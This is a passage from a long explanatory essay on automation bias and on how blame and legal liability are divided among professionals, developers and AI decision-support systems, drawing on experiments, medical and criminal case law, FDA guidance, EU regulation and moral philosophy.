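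The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, but reading the scan first may have persuaded participants that the radiologist had exercised independent judgement rather than just dismissed the AI. In Fogliato's experiment, however, veterinary radiologists who committed to a judgement before seeing the AI's advice became less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. A hospital that adopts double reading to protect its doctors in court could therefore find that they reject more good advice. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether double reading also reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

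### How people divide blame between human and machine

People who blame a professional less for following a machine do not necessarily blame the machine more. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked 200 Americans about bail cases drawn from Florida records. In each case, a judge followed advice from either an AI program or another judge. Participants rated the adviser's responsibility in eight senses of the word.

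Participants in the experiment blamed AI and human advisers about equally, though blame and the duty to compensate were the senses of responsibility they applied least. They were more willing to say that the human adviser had the task, the authority and the necessary skill than to say the same of the AI. Most of all, they wanted both kinds of adviser to justify their advice. Participants did not rate the judge who made the decision, so the experiment does not show whether blaming the AI reduced the blame on the judge.

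In the main study of *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose AI warning assistant was either on or off, and rated how responsible each was on a 200-point scale. When the car crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been on, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. The driver still scored 68 points higher than the assistant. When the car avoided a crash, the driver and the assistant received roughly equal credit. Participants divided responsibility this way even though they described the assistant as a tool.

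In a second experiment, 194 people read about a crash in a car with a warning device that used no AI. Participants held the device no more responsible when it was on than when it was off, and Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility only with AI. However, participants rated the driver 17 points less responsible when the device was on. The main analysis did not find this drop significant, but its reported interval (6 to 29 points) excludes zero, so an ordinary alarm may also slightly reduce the responsibility assigned to a driver. The experiments compared assistants that were on with assistants that were off, and did not compare drivers who heeded a warning with drivers who ignored one.

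People seem to blame the machine less when it shares control with a person. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, each either a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was avoiding a pedestrian and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who made the mistake, and blamed humans and machines about equally.

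In other stories, both drivers made a mistake: the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in the first study, which had 786 participants. In a second study, blame for the machine averaged 76 points when it drove alone and 60 when a human was supposed to be watching it. The difference between human and machine disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

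These machines controlled the car, so they did more than advise. But a human who fails to correct a machine's mistake is in much the same position as an operator who follows bad advice, and the result gives some experimental support to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* similarly reports that participants judged a supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when an AI worked under supervision than when it was fully autonomous. They judged the other people and organisations associated with the AI more responsible when it was autonomous.

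Longin's results and Awad's are compatible, because a driver may get less blame with a machine's help than without it and still get more blame than the machine.

### The four cases of the engine fire

None of these experiments was about pilots, but most of their results fit into the same table as the engine-fire warning.

| | Professional follows | Professional overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Good outcome, with less credit than for an unaided success | Bad outcome, usually with the most blame |
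| Advice wrong | Bad outcome, with less blame than for overriding good advice | Good outcome, but hardly any evidence on praise |

The experiments agree most about the two cases that end badly. Pezzo and Pezzo, Tobia and colleagues, and Bernstein's team all found that people judged a professional more severely for overriding good advice than for following bad advice. In the filmed trial, this difference appeared in the punishment.

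The two studies differ on whether overriding good advice is judged more harshly than having had no advice. In the 2006 study, the two were judged about the same. In the 2025 brain case, the radiologist lost the support of almost a fifth of the jurors by overriding good advice. This may be because people expect more of a modern AI than they did of an earlier diagnostic aid, but the studies also used different stories, participants and questions.

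It may be fair to blame a professional more for overriding a system than for following it. A professional who overrides a correct warning can't plead ignorance, and when a good system and a competent professional disagree, the system is usually right. But that argument depends on how accurate the system is and on what information the professional had that the system lacked, and jurors often heard about neither. Their judgements changed when they were given error rates, which suggests that they had been guessing how accurate the system was.

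If successful overrides go unnoticed while failed ones lead to lawsuits, professionals will base their idea of what happens to people who override almost entirely on the failures.

### From a short story to a verdict

Most of these participants read a brief story alone and answered questions. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, see witnesses and argue with one another. Deliberation could correct a mistaken belief that AI is infallible, or spread it to other jurors. The filmed trial, the closest of these studies to a courtroom, found that the aid had no effect on the verdict itself, which is a little worrying for the other results. However, the Alvarado score is much simpler than modern AI, and jurors may not have regarded it as a rival expert.

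Participants also judged with hindsight. They knew that the patient had been harmed and could usually work out whether the doctor or the system had been right, but the doctor knew neither when deciding. Even a well-founded override can turn out badly, and a juror who hears only about that case may think the doctor was stubborn. An experiment could separate blame for overriding from blame for being wrong by asking people to judge the decision before they learn the outcome.

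In Penn State's announcement of the 2026 follow-up, Bernstein says that people's perception of AI, and its effect on human liability, is also changing quickly. The exact percentages may become outdated sooner than the general pattern. They can still affect cases that never reach a jury, since lawyers settle most malpractice claims after considering what a jury would have done.

### Following advice to be safe

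If overriding brings more blame when things go wrong, professionals have a reason to follow advice they doubt. Suppose a doctor thinks that following a recommendation carries a 6% risk of harming the patient and overriding it a 5% risk, and that after a harm, jurors find against half of the doctors who followed advice and three-quarters of those who overrode it. The doctor then has a 3% chance of losing a lawsuit by following the recommendation and a 3.75% chance by overriding it, even though overriding is safer for the patient. With these figures, overriding would lower the doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit only if it reduced the risk of harm by more than a third.

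The verdict rates in this example resemble those in the brain case, but Bernstein's experiment did not compare agreeing and disagreeing with the same AI finding. When an AI reports a bleed, a radiologist who wrongly disagrees may miss it, while one who wrongly agrees may cause needless tests or withhold a useful drug. Nobody asked jurors about the second mistake. If they would judge it leniently, the legally safe course is to report whatever the AI flags, and radiologists who did so to protect themselves would raise more false alarms.

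The chemotherapy experiments come closer to a doctor's actual choice. They suggest the pressure is strongest when the AI recommends standard treatment and weak when it recommends something unusual. Tobia and colleagues add that the chance of being sued also depends on how likely the doctor is to cause harm. A doctor who is very confident that the advice would injure the patient should still override it, even from a selfish point of view.

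Professionals probably know how others will judge them. The medical students in Pezzo and Pezzo's second experiment were less harsh than the undergraduates but accurately predicted the undergraduates' answers. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, 32% were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors were wary of the legal risk if their own assessment of a psychiatric patient differed from the AI's recommendation.

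However, one psychiatrist in those interviews thought that a doctor who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient then died by suicide. Someone who expects blame for either choice has less reason to follow the advice just to protect themselves.

Neither study observed doctors changing a decision because of these worries. Only 6% of the radiologists said they examined a scan less thoroughly after the AI had classified it as normal, but that question was about attention, and people may not notice or admit doing this. The dermatology physicians often rejected CORA's good advice, but they were answering test questions, with no patient who could sue. The evidence that doctors fear overriding is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they follow advice defensively.

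Researchers could test this directly by giving doctors the same cases and advice, and telling only some of them that they would have to defend any override. The most important cases would be those in which the doctor has information that the system lacks, because the patient has the most to lose there if the doctor follows the advice to avoid blame.

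## What does the law say in medicine, courts and public administration?

Courts have issued very few judgments on doctors who override decision-support systems, so lawyers mostly predict how courts would rule by applying ordinary malpractice rules. Under those rules, a doctor is liable for injuring a patient by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent colleague would have done.

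### Why the standard of care protects ordinary treatment

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies these rules to eight scenarios. The scenarios differ in whether the AI system recommends the standard treatment or an unusual one, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

| Advice | Doctor follows | Doctor rejects |
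|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment, right for the patient | No injury | Injury and liability |
| Standard treatment, wrong for the patient | Injury but no liability | No injury |
| Unusual treatment, right for the patient | No injury | Injury but no liability |
| Unusual treatment, wrong for the patient | Injury and liability | No injury |

Four of these scenarios end in injury, and the doctor is liable in two of them. One of the liable doctors overrode the system and the other followed it, but both departed from standard treatment. The other two doctors gave standard treatment and are not liable, although one of them rejected advice that would have prevented the injury. The advice itself has no legal effect in this analysis, so the same two doctors would be liable if all four had made the same choices without AI.

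In the chemotherapy experiments, potential American jurors judged a doctor more leniently for following the AI, whichever dose the doctor gave. If real juries do the same, following the system's advice might protect doctors somewhat more than the table suggests.

Judges and jurors are not medical experts, so they compare a doctor's care with what other doctors do. This discourages doctors from experimenting on patients, but also from using AI to improve on current practice. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that the legally "safest" use of medical AI is to confirm what the doctor already intended to do. A doctor who uses AI only this way benefits little when it finds a better treatment than the usual one.

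Price and colleagues expected the law to change in stages. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, they predicted that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment well before they held doctors liable for rejecting its advice. MedTech Dive reports that AI may eventually become part of the standard of care. A doctor who rejected its advice would then need a good reason, much as Friedman and Kahn predicted for hospitals that used APACHE.

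The table fits treatment better than diagnosis because it covers choices between standard and unusual treatments, and a radiologist who overlooks a bleed has not made such a choice. The legal question is whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, and the software's alert is some evidence that it was visible. The alert can therefore hurt the radiologist's case even if using the software is not yet standard practice.

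### What courts have decided so far

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some from outside health care. Few of the decisions concerned AI specifically, and the courts did not seem to distinguish it from traditional software.

The case that most closely involves automation bias is Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Physicians used a program to screen a young man for heart disease. He had a family history of congenital heart defects, but the program wrongly classified him as "normal" and the physicians accepted the result. He died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the physicians should have scrutinised the output or reached the right conclusion independently.

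The court did, however, dismiss the ordinary negligence claim against the program's developer, partly because the developer was not a healthcare provider under state law and partly because its licence gave physicians the final decision. The patient was not a party to that licence, yet it helped determine whom his family could sue. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites the case as a reason for companies to use contracts as a defence. It also suggests that their marketing and training should present AI tools as a supplement to independent medical judgement.

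Other courts have allowed claims against developers. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, physicians believed they had scheduled a medication when they had not, and the court upheld a claim that the drug-management software had a defective user interface. This fault was in a tool for carrying out decisions, and may be easier to identify than a fault in advice. In a non-medical case, however, a court dismissed design-defect claims because it did not regard algorithms as products.

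Injured patients face further obstacles when they sue developers. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs must identify a specific design defect, not just show that the software made an error. Most states also require them to show that a reasonable, safer design existed, which is difficult for someone who cannot inspect the system. If patients sue the doctor, it is hard to prove that the doctor should have known the output was unreliable for the injured patient, because AI often performs better for some groups of patients than for others.

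Hospitals have more bargaining power than patients. Mello and Guha advise them to negotiate contracts in which developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. Such a clause divides the financial burden between the developer and the hospital, but does not by itself protect the doctor's reputation or licence.

In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) criticise this default position, in which software companies insist that the clinician makes the final decision and so must answer for it. They consider it an example of Elish's moral crumple zone. The employer usually pays the damages, but a lawsuit can still harm a clinician professionally and personally, and a software company that never pays has little incentive to make its system safer than profit requires.

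They also doubt that clinicians can catch the errors. A hospital buys such a system because it can process information in ways that a clinician cannot, so a clinician who disagrees with it may have missed what it found. This objection is strong when the clinician has no independent evidence, but weaker in a case like *Sampson*, where a family history of heart defects, if the physicians knew about it, was a reason to question a "normal" result.

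Professional bodies have mostly kept the doctor responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations and should be ready to explain why they followed them. Britain's General Medical Council also considers doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. These statements concern professional duties. They do not bind a court deciding whether to compensate a patient, or clear the hospital or the developer of responsibility.

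Doctors seem to accept this. According to Medical Economics (2025), Sara Gerke's team held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who generally agreed that final responsibility was theirs even when they used AI. They did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, but many expected it to become so. Eighteen volunteers cannot represent the profession, and surgeons may be more used to taking charge than other doctors.

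### When a doctor's review replaces the regulator's

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and reviews many of them before companies may sell them. A 2016 law removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces;
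- it works with ordinary medical information, such as test results, patient records and clinical guidelines;
- it gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement;
- it enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Under the criterion about images, software that finds bleeds in brain scans or growths in the bowel remains a device, however clearly it shows the basis for its results. For other software, much depends on whether the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, which patients their data came from, and how well it performed. The software should also show the doctor when information about the patient is missing or unexpected.

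In the guidance, the FDA explains that some software cannot meet this last criterion because of automation bias, which it says increases when people must act urgently. The FDA treats software for time-critical decisions as a device because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may escape regulation, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours may not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not said where it draws the line between those cases.

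The current version, dated 29 January 2026, is more permissive than the 2022 one. The FDA still says that software giving one specific directive fails the third criterion. But it no longer intends to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the revision lets companies sell more products without premarket review.

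The guidance affects who checks the software, but it does not determine who pays when a patient is hurt. If a product meets the four criteria, the FDA need not examine it before sale. The reasoning is that a doctor can examine each recommendation. The regulator therefore has less responsibility, and more depends on the doctor and the hospital that chose the product.

How well this works depends on whether doctors can judge the reasons they see. The dermatology physicians checked CORA's sources, as the FDA's criterion is meant to make possible, but they usually gave up a correct answer if a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

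American law therefore gives developers two reasons to leave the decision to the doctor. Doing so helps keep software outside FDA review, and in *Sampson* it helped the developer defeat a negligence claim. However, Mello and Guha explain that patients cannot bring state injury claims over certain devices the FDA has already cleared. A developer whose software is not legally a device presumably cannot use that protection.

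### A risk score in a Wisconsin courtroom

Judges who use risk scores have little reason to fear a lawsuit, but a defendant can appeal. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing an officer and taking a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three scales.

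The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, which he said suggested "you're extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision. Loomis argued on appeal that using the score had violated his right to due process. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy. He also objected that the score was based on group data instead of on him as an individual, and that it took his sex into account.

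In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal but limited how judges may use risk scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider one when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, as long as the score does not determine the decision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

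The court also required a written warning in every report that contains a COMPAS score. The warning must tell the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
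- its developers designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

This leaves responsibility with the judge and adds a duty to explain the sentence without relying on the score, but it doesn't require the makers of COMPAS to disclose anything. The judge must decide how much weight to give a number without knowing how the company produced it, so the knowledge condition for responsibility is only partly met. The justices were in a similar position at the appeal hearing. Justice Abrahamson wrote that they repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused to accept a brief from the company even though, in her words, the court "needed all the help it could get."

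The limits are also difficult to apply. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community, but not when deciding whether to impose prison, even though the first decision often settles the second. A ProPublica report in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* similarly says that judges may find the instructions hard to follow. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that a judge may "consider" the score, meaning weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it.

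That distinction is sound, but an appeal court has few ways to tell which of the two a judge did. In Loomis's case, the court accepted the sentencing judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". He may well have been right, but pilots in the 1998 simulator study sincerely remembered evidence that had never existed, and a judge can be sincerely mistaken in the same way about what influenced a sentence.

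The written warning may also be ineffective. It is more informative than the word "Verify", which did not help Skitka's students, but it too appears every time and does not show which scores are inaccurate.

A more promising check is how often people depart from the scores. The opinion notes that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not take into account. If a court's records showed that its judges almost never departed from the scores, that would be a reason to ask whether they were doing more than considering the scores. The Wisconsin court did not require anyone to keep such records.

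### When the score is the decision

Seven years later, European judges treated this kind of pattern as legally important. SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks. A person known in the proceedings as OQ complained about how it handled personal data, but the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act. An administrative court in Wiesbaden then referred a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

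The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent or authorised by law. According to National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*, SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions itself and that any harm came from the independent decisions of those who used its scores.

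In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the score counted as a decision because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal.

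In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges also warned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision and the score was merely preparation. A rejected applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank might not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. SCHUFA would know, but could say it had made no decision that it needed to explain.

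The ruling therefore gives the producer of a score some of the duties of a decision-maker. The producer must have a lawful basis for automated decisions and be able to give people meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. The producer's duties do not release the bank from its own.

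Wisconsin's court and the CJEU faced a similar question about whether a score decides the case when a person formally has the last word. The Wisconsin court looks at the judge's reasons in the particular case and treats the judge as the decision-maker if those reasons could support the sentence without the score. The CJEU instead considers how users usually behave, so a formal power to disagree counts for little if they hardly ever use it. Cummings's account of the Patriot missile crews, who had ten seconds to veto the computer, supports the CJEU's approach.

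The two rulings do not directly conflict, because the Wisconsin case concerned the fairness of a criminal sentence and the CJEU case concerned rights over personal data. A separate EU directive has a similar rule for data in criminal justice. Under the Wisconsin test, judges could refuse probation to nearly every high scorer as long as they wrote adequate reasons each time. The CJEU's test would detect that pattern, but it could also count against officials who do their job properly, because even a careful official will seldom depart from a very accurate system.

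In European public administration, an official's signature is not enough to take a decision outside Article 22. Guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If a benefits office rejects nearly every claim that its software marks as suspicious, it would have to show that its officials really examine the claims to stay outside Article 22. Evidence of what the officials looked at would be better than a count of how often they disagreed with the software.

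### Duties for those who build and use AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to ensure this kind of examination in advance. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include many systems that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits or the risk of reoffending, some that assist judges, and AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. The duties largely do not apply to aircraft because aviation has its own safety law.

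Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of what the article explicitly calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system, particularly if it gives recommendations for human decisions.

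Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, meaning the hospital, bank or public office that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. It must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A benefits office that gave its officials half a minute per case would probably struggle to show that it had met the oversight duty.

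Both articles move responsibility towards organisations. They impose no new duty on the individual doctor or official, who may gain a defence if their employer never provided the training or authority that Article 26 requires. However, the Act enforces these duties mainly through fines and does not itself compensate victims. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

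Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since explaining the bias to Skitka's students did not reduce their omission errors. A provider could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a training module that does not reduce these errors.

Nobody has to comply with these duties yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, European hospitals and public offices must rely on older rules, including Article 22.

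A system on the list is not high-risk, and will be exempt from the duties, if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. SCHUFA made a similar argument about its scores. But the exception never covers a system that profiles individuals, so a credit agency could not rely on it.

### Who pays when the software is defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, requires manufacturers to compensate people for injuries caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. It makes clear that software is a product, including software used over the internet. This rules out the objection that software is not a product, which has helped American developers in court.

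It also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity would make a defect excessively difficult for the injured person to prove, showing that a defect was likely can be enough for the court to presume it. The manufacturer may rebut that presumption.

A manufacturer also cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, so a licence like the one in *Sampson* would not protect it against a patient's claim. Its liability to the patient stays the same even if someone else, such as a doctor, contributed to the harm, though it may be able to recover part of the money from that person under national law.

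Wrong advice is not necessarily evidence of a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a diagnostic system to be right every time. A manufacturer might also argue that it told doctors to check the output. Patients could answer that courts must consider a product's foreseeable uses, and that decades of experiments have made over-reliance foreseeable. No court has yet decided this question under the new rules.

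The directive makes manufacturers more liable. Doctors and hospitals remain liable under national law for their own negligence, though a patient who can claim from a manufacturer without proving fault may have less reason to sue them. The directive doesn't help someone who loses a loan or a benefit because of a bad score, since it covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss.

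The directive's new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier products. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, and they have moved at different speeds. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. A patient generally cannot sue a company under the directive alone, so patients in a country that misses the deadline will have to rely on existing national law.

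California has taken a narrower step with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously, a defense that could leave the victim with nobody to sue.

AB 316 probably has little practical effect on decision support. A doctor who follows a program's advice has acted personally, so could hardly claim that the program acted alone. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, about what they could have foreseen and about the fault of others. A doctor can therefore argue that the developer hid a known weakness, and the developer can reply that any careful doctor would have noticed the error. AB 316 leaves the court to divide the fault between them.

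## If the operator is less responsible, who becomes more responsible?

Under AB 316, a court has to look for fault among people and companies. Some philosophers have proposed holding the machine itself accountable, and others think nobody is responsible for certain harms.

### Could the machine answer for its advice?

A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation said that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. The philosopher Trystan Goetze reproduces the slide in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

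Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a system can be a moral agent even without a mind or free will. They count a system as an agent if it is interactive (it responds to its surroundings by changing state), autonomous (it can change state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). It is also a moral agent if its actions can do good or harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare such systems with dogs. An owner can correct a dog that damages property, although few people would consider the dog morally responsible. In the same way, people could modify or delete a harmful program when it is too hard to divide responsibility among the humans involved.

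Accountability in this sense means being open to correction, which is a much weaker requirement than having to explain and justify a decision. An airline can correct a faulty fire detector by replacing it, but the passengers still want an explanation, which the detector can't give.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on what the observer can see. Floridi and Sanders discuss Menace, a device from the early 1960s that learned to play noughts and crosses. It consisted of matchboxes full of coloured beads that stood for possible moves. After each game, its keeper added beads for moves that led to a win or draw and removed beads for those that led to a loss. Menace counts as an agent for someone who watches only the games and sees it adapt, but not for someone who can also see the beads and sees it follow a fixed rule.

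On this view, a diagnostic program that learns from its cases would be an agent to the doctor, who cannot see the code, but not to the developer. A company could therefore make its product more of an agent by keeping the code secret. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some descriptions of a system suit a given purpose better than others, but the best description for finding out who should answer for a harm surely includes the code and the people who wrote it.

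Daniel Dennett set a higher standard in 1997, asking when a computer could be morally responsible in the full sense. By the encyclopedia's account, he thought people could already predict many computers' behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to them, but that these computers lacked the ability to reflect on those states, to have beliefs about their own beliefs. He thought HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would qualify. Language models now write fluently about their own reasoning, so it is harder to tell from a system's output whether it meets Dennett's condition.

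Critics object that computers lack other requirements for responsibility. Deborah Johnson argues that a computer has no intentions, only functions that reflect the intentions of its designers and users. Treating it as an independent agent would distract from the people who decide how it may operate. Robert Sparrow argues that nobody can punish a machine, because it cannot suffer. Carissa Véliz calls computers "moral zombies", because they may act like moral agents but feel nothing.

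Sparrow's objection needs qualifying, because a company cannot suffer either, yet a French court fined Airbus. A fine can influence a company because it costs the owners money and managers want to avoid another. Deleting a program influences its makers in this way only if they lose something by it, in which case the penalty falls on them.

Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, set stricter conditions. They require a moral agent to do the right thing for appropriate reasons, be self-conscious, have a concept of morality and be, in some sense, alive. They conclude that existing machines don't meet these conditions, though people may sometimes have to treat one as if it were a moral agent. The requirement of life is open to dispute, but a fire detector fails the first condition because it has no reasons for what it does. The debate about more capable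 systems continues. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, assess Floridi's view alongside the standard account of moral agency.

### Too many contributors

Even if the machine is not held responsible, dozens of people may have helped to cause a harm, which makes it difficult to determine who was responsible for what. This is called the problem of many hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine resulted from software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and inadequate follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person, because any one of the failings might not have been fatal on its own.

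An engineer who skips a safety test is at fault for skipping it, even if many colleagues also made mistakes. But when many people are involved, it is harder to prove who did what and to divide the compensation. Helen Nissenbaum thought people accept this difficulty too readily as an excuse. She listed three other barriers to accountability: treating software bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it.

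Don Gotterbarn, who helped write a code of ethics for computing professionals, argues that programmers often define their work too narrowly. He describes one who wrote a program to move an X-ray device up or down a pole to the height a technician set. The programmer solved that problem without considering that someone might be in the way. A technician later set the device to table height while a patient was still underneath, and it crushed the patient to death.

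Gotterbarn concludes that professionals should ask beforehand what could go wrong, instead of asking afterwards whom to blame. Adding people to a project does not reduce this duty. A programmer must still look for dangers even when a tester has the same duty.

### Do the designers owe anything to the patient?

Graber and Bailey (2016), in *The wizard behind the curtain*, compare the designer of a medical advice program to a consultant, a specialist who advises a doctor without taking over the patient's care. The doctor may ignore the consultant's opinion, but the consultant is still responsible for its accuracy. Graber and Bailey argue that the same is true of designers, meaning the people who develop the decision rules and not those who only write the code. They regard these designers as a kind of healthcare provider, with a duty to act in patients' interests and avoid harming them.

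Textbook authors also influence treatment, and nobody thinks this makes them providers. Graber and Bailey reply that a book offers general information, which the doctor must apply, whereas a program combines one patient's symptoms and test results into a likely diagnosis, usually in a way the doctor cannot inspect. Patients choose a doctor whose judgement they trust, and may not know that a program contributes to it.

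The comparison works best for older expert systems, which follow rules written by people. The designers of a system that learns from data may have no opinion about a particular case. They chose the data and the tests, and decided when the system was good enough to release. Those choices affect every patient, so the designers resemble a drug company more than Graber and Bailey allow. But this hardly weakens their duty, since people expect drug companies to take great care.

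Graber and Bailey also suggest how to divide the blame. If a doctor departs from a consultant's advice and the patient suffers, people attribute the harm to the doctor. If the two agreed, people attribute it to both. On this view, a doctor who follows bad advice still shares responsibility for the result. A program that lets the doctor review each step of its reasoning reduces its designer's responsibility but doesn't eliminate it.

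Smith and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking who acted voluntarily and could have foreseen the harm. A company that sells software to advise doctors chose to take part in clinical decisions. It can foresee that some outputs will be wrong, though not which ones, and that doctors will accept some of the wrong ones. Telling doctors to check everything does not relieve the company of its duty, because it markets the software as able to do what doctors cannot.

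Smith and colleagues give the example of an experimental system that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals treated asthmatic patients so intensively that they died less often than other pneumonia patients, and the system learned that asthma lowered the risk. No hospital used the system, but one that did might have sent home patients who needed intensive care. Smith and colleagues would hold both the doctor and the company responsible, since a doctor should know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and the company should have checked what its system had learned. If no doctor could have noticed the error, the doctor would be less responsible, but the company would not.

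In a 2015 chapter on medicine quoted by Smith and colleagues, Whitby likewise argued that the designers and builders of a system that gives inappropriate advice "must share responsibility" for the medical consequences. Smith and colleagues propose treating the company as a group with duties of its own, because it would be nearly impossible to discover which employee's work had led to a particular recommendation.

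### The people who design the procedure

A hospital or public office decides whether to use a system and writes the rules for its use. The political scientists Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described in 2002 how automation had moved discretion within government. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "street-level bureaucrats", such as tax inspectors and welfare officers, had once decided how to apply the rules to individuals. Responsibility then moved to "system-level bureaucrats", the managers and computer experts who turn laws and policies into algorithms. For example, a speed camera cannot let a speeding driver off with a warning as a police officer can.

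With decision support, unlike with a speed camera, an official still decides each case, but someone else decides which cases need attention. Suppose an office receives 10,000 benefit claims, 100 of them fraudulent, and can set its software to be strict or lenient.

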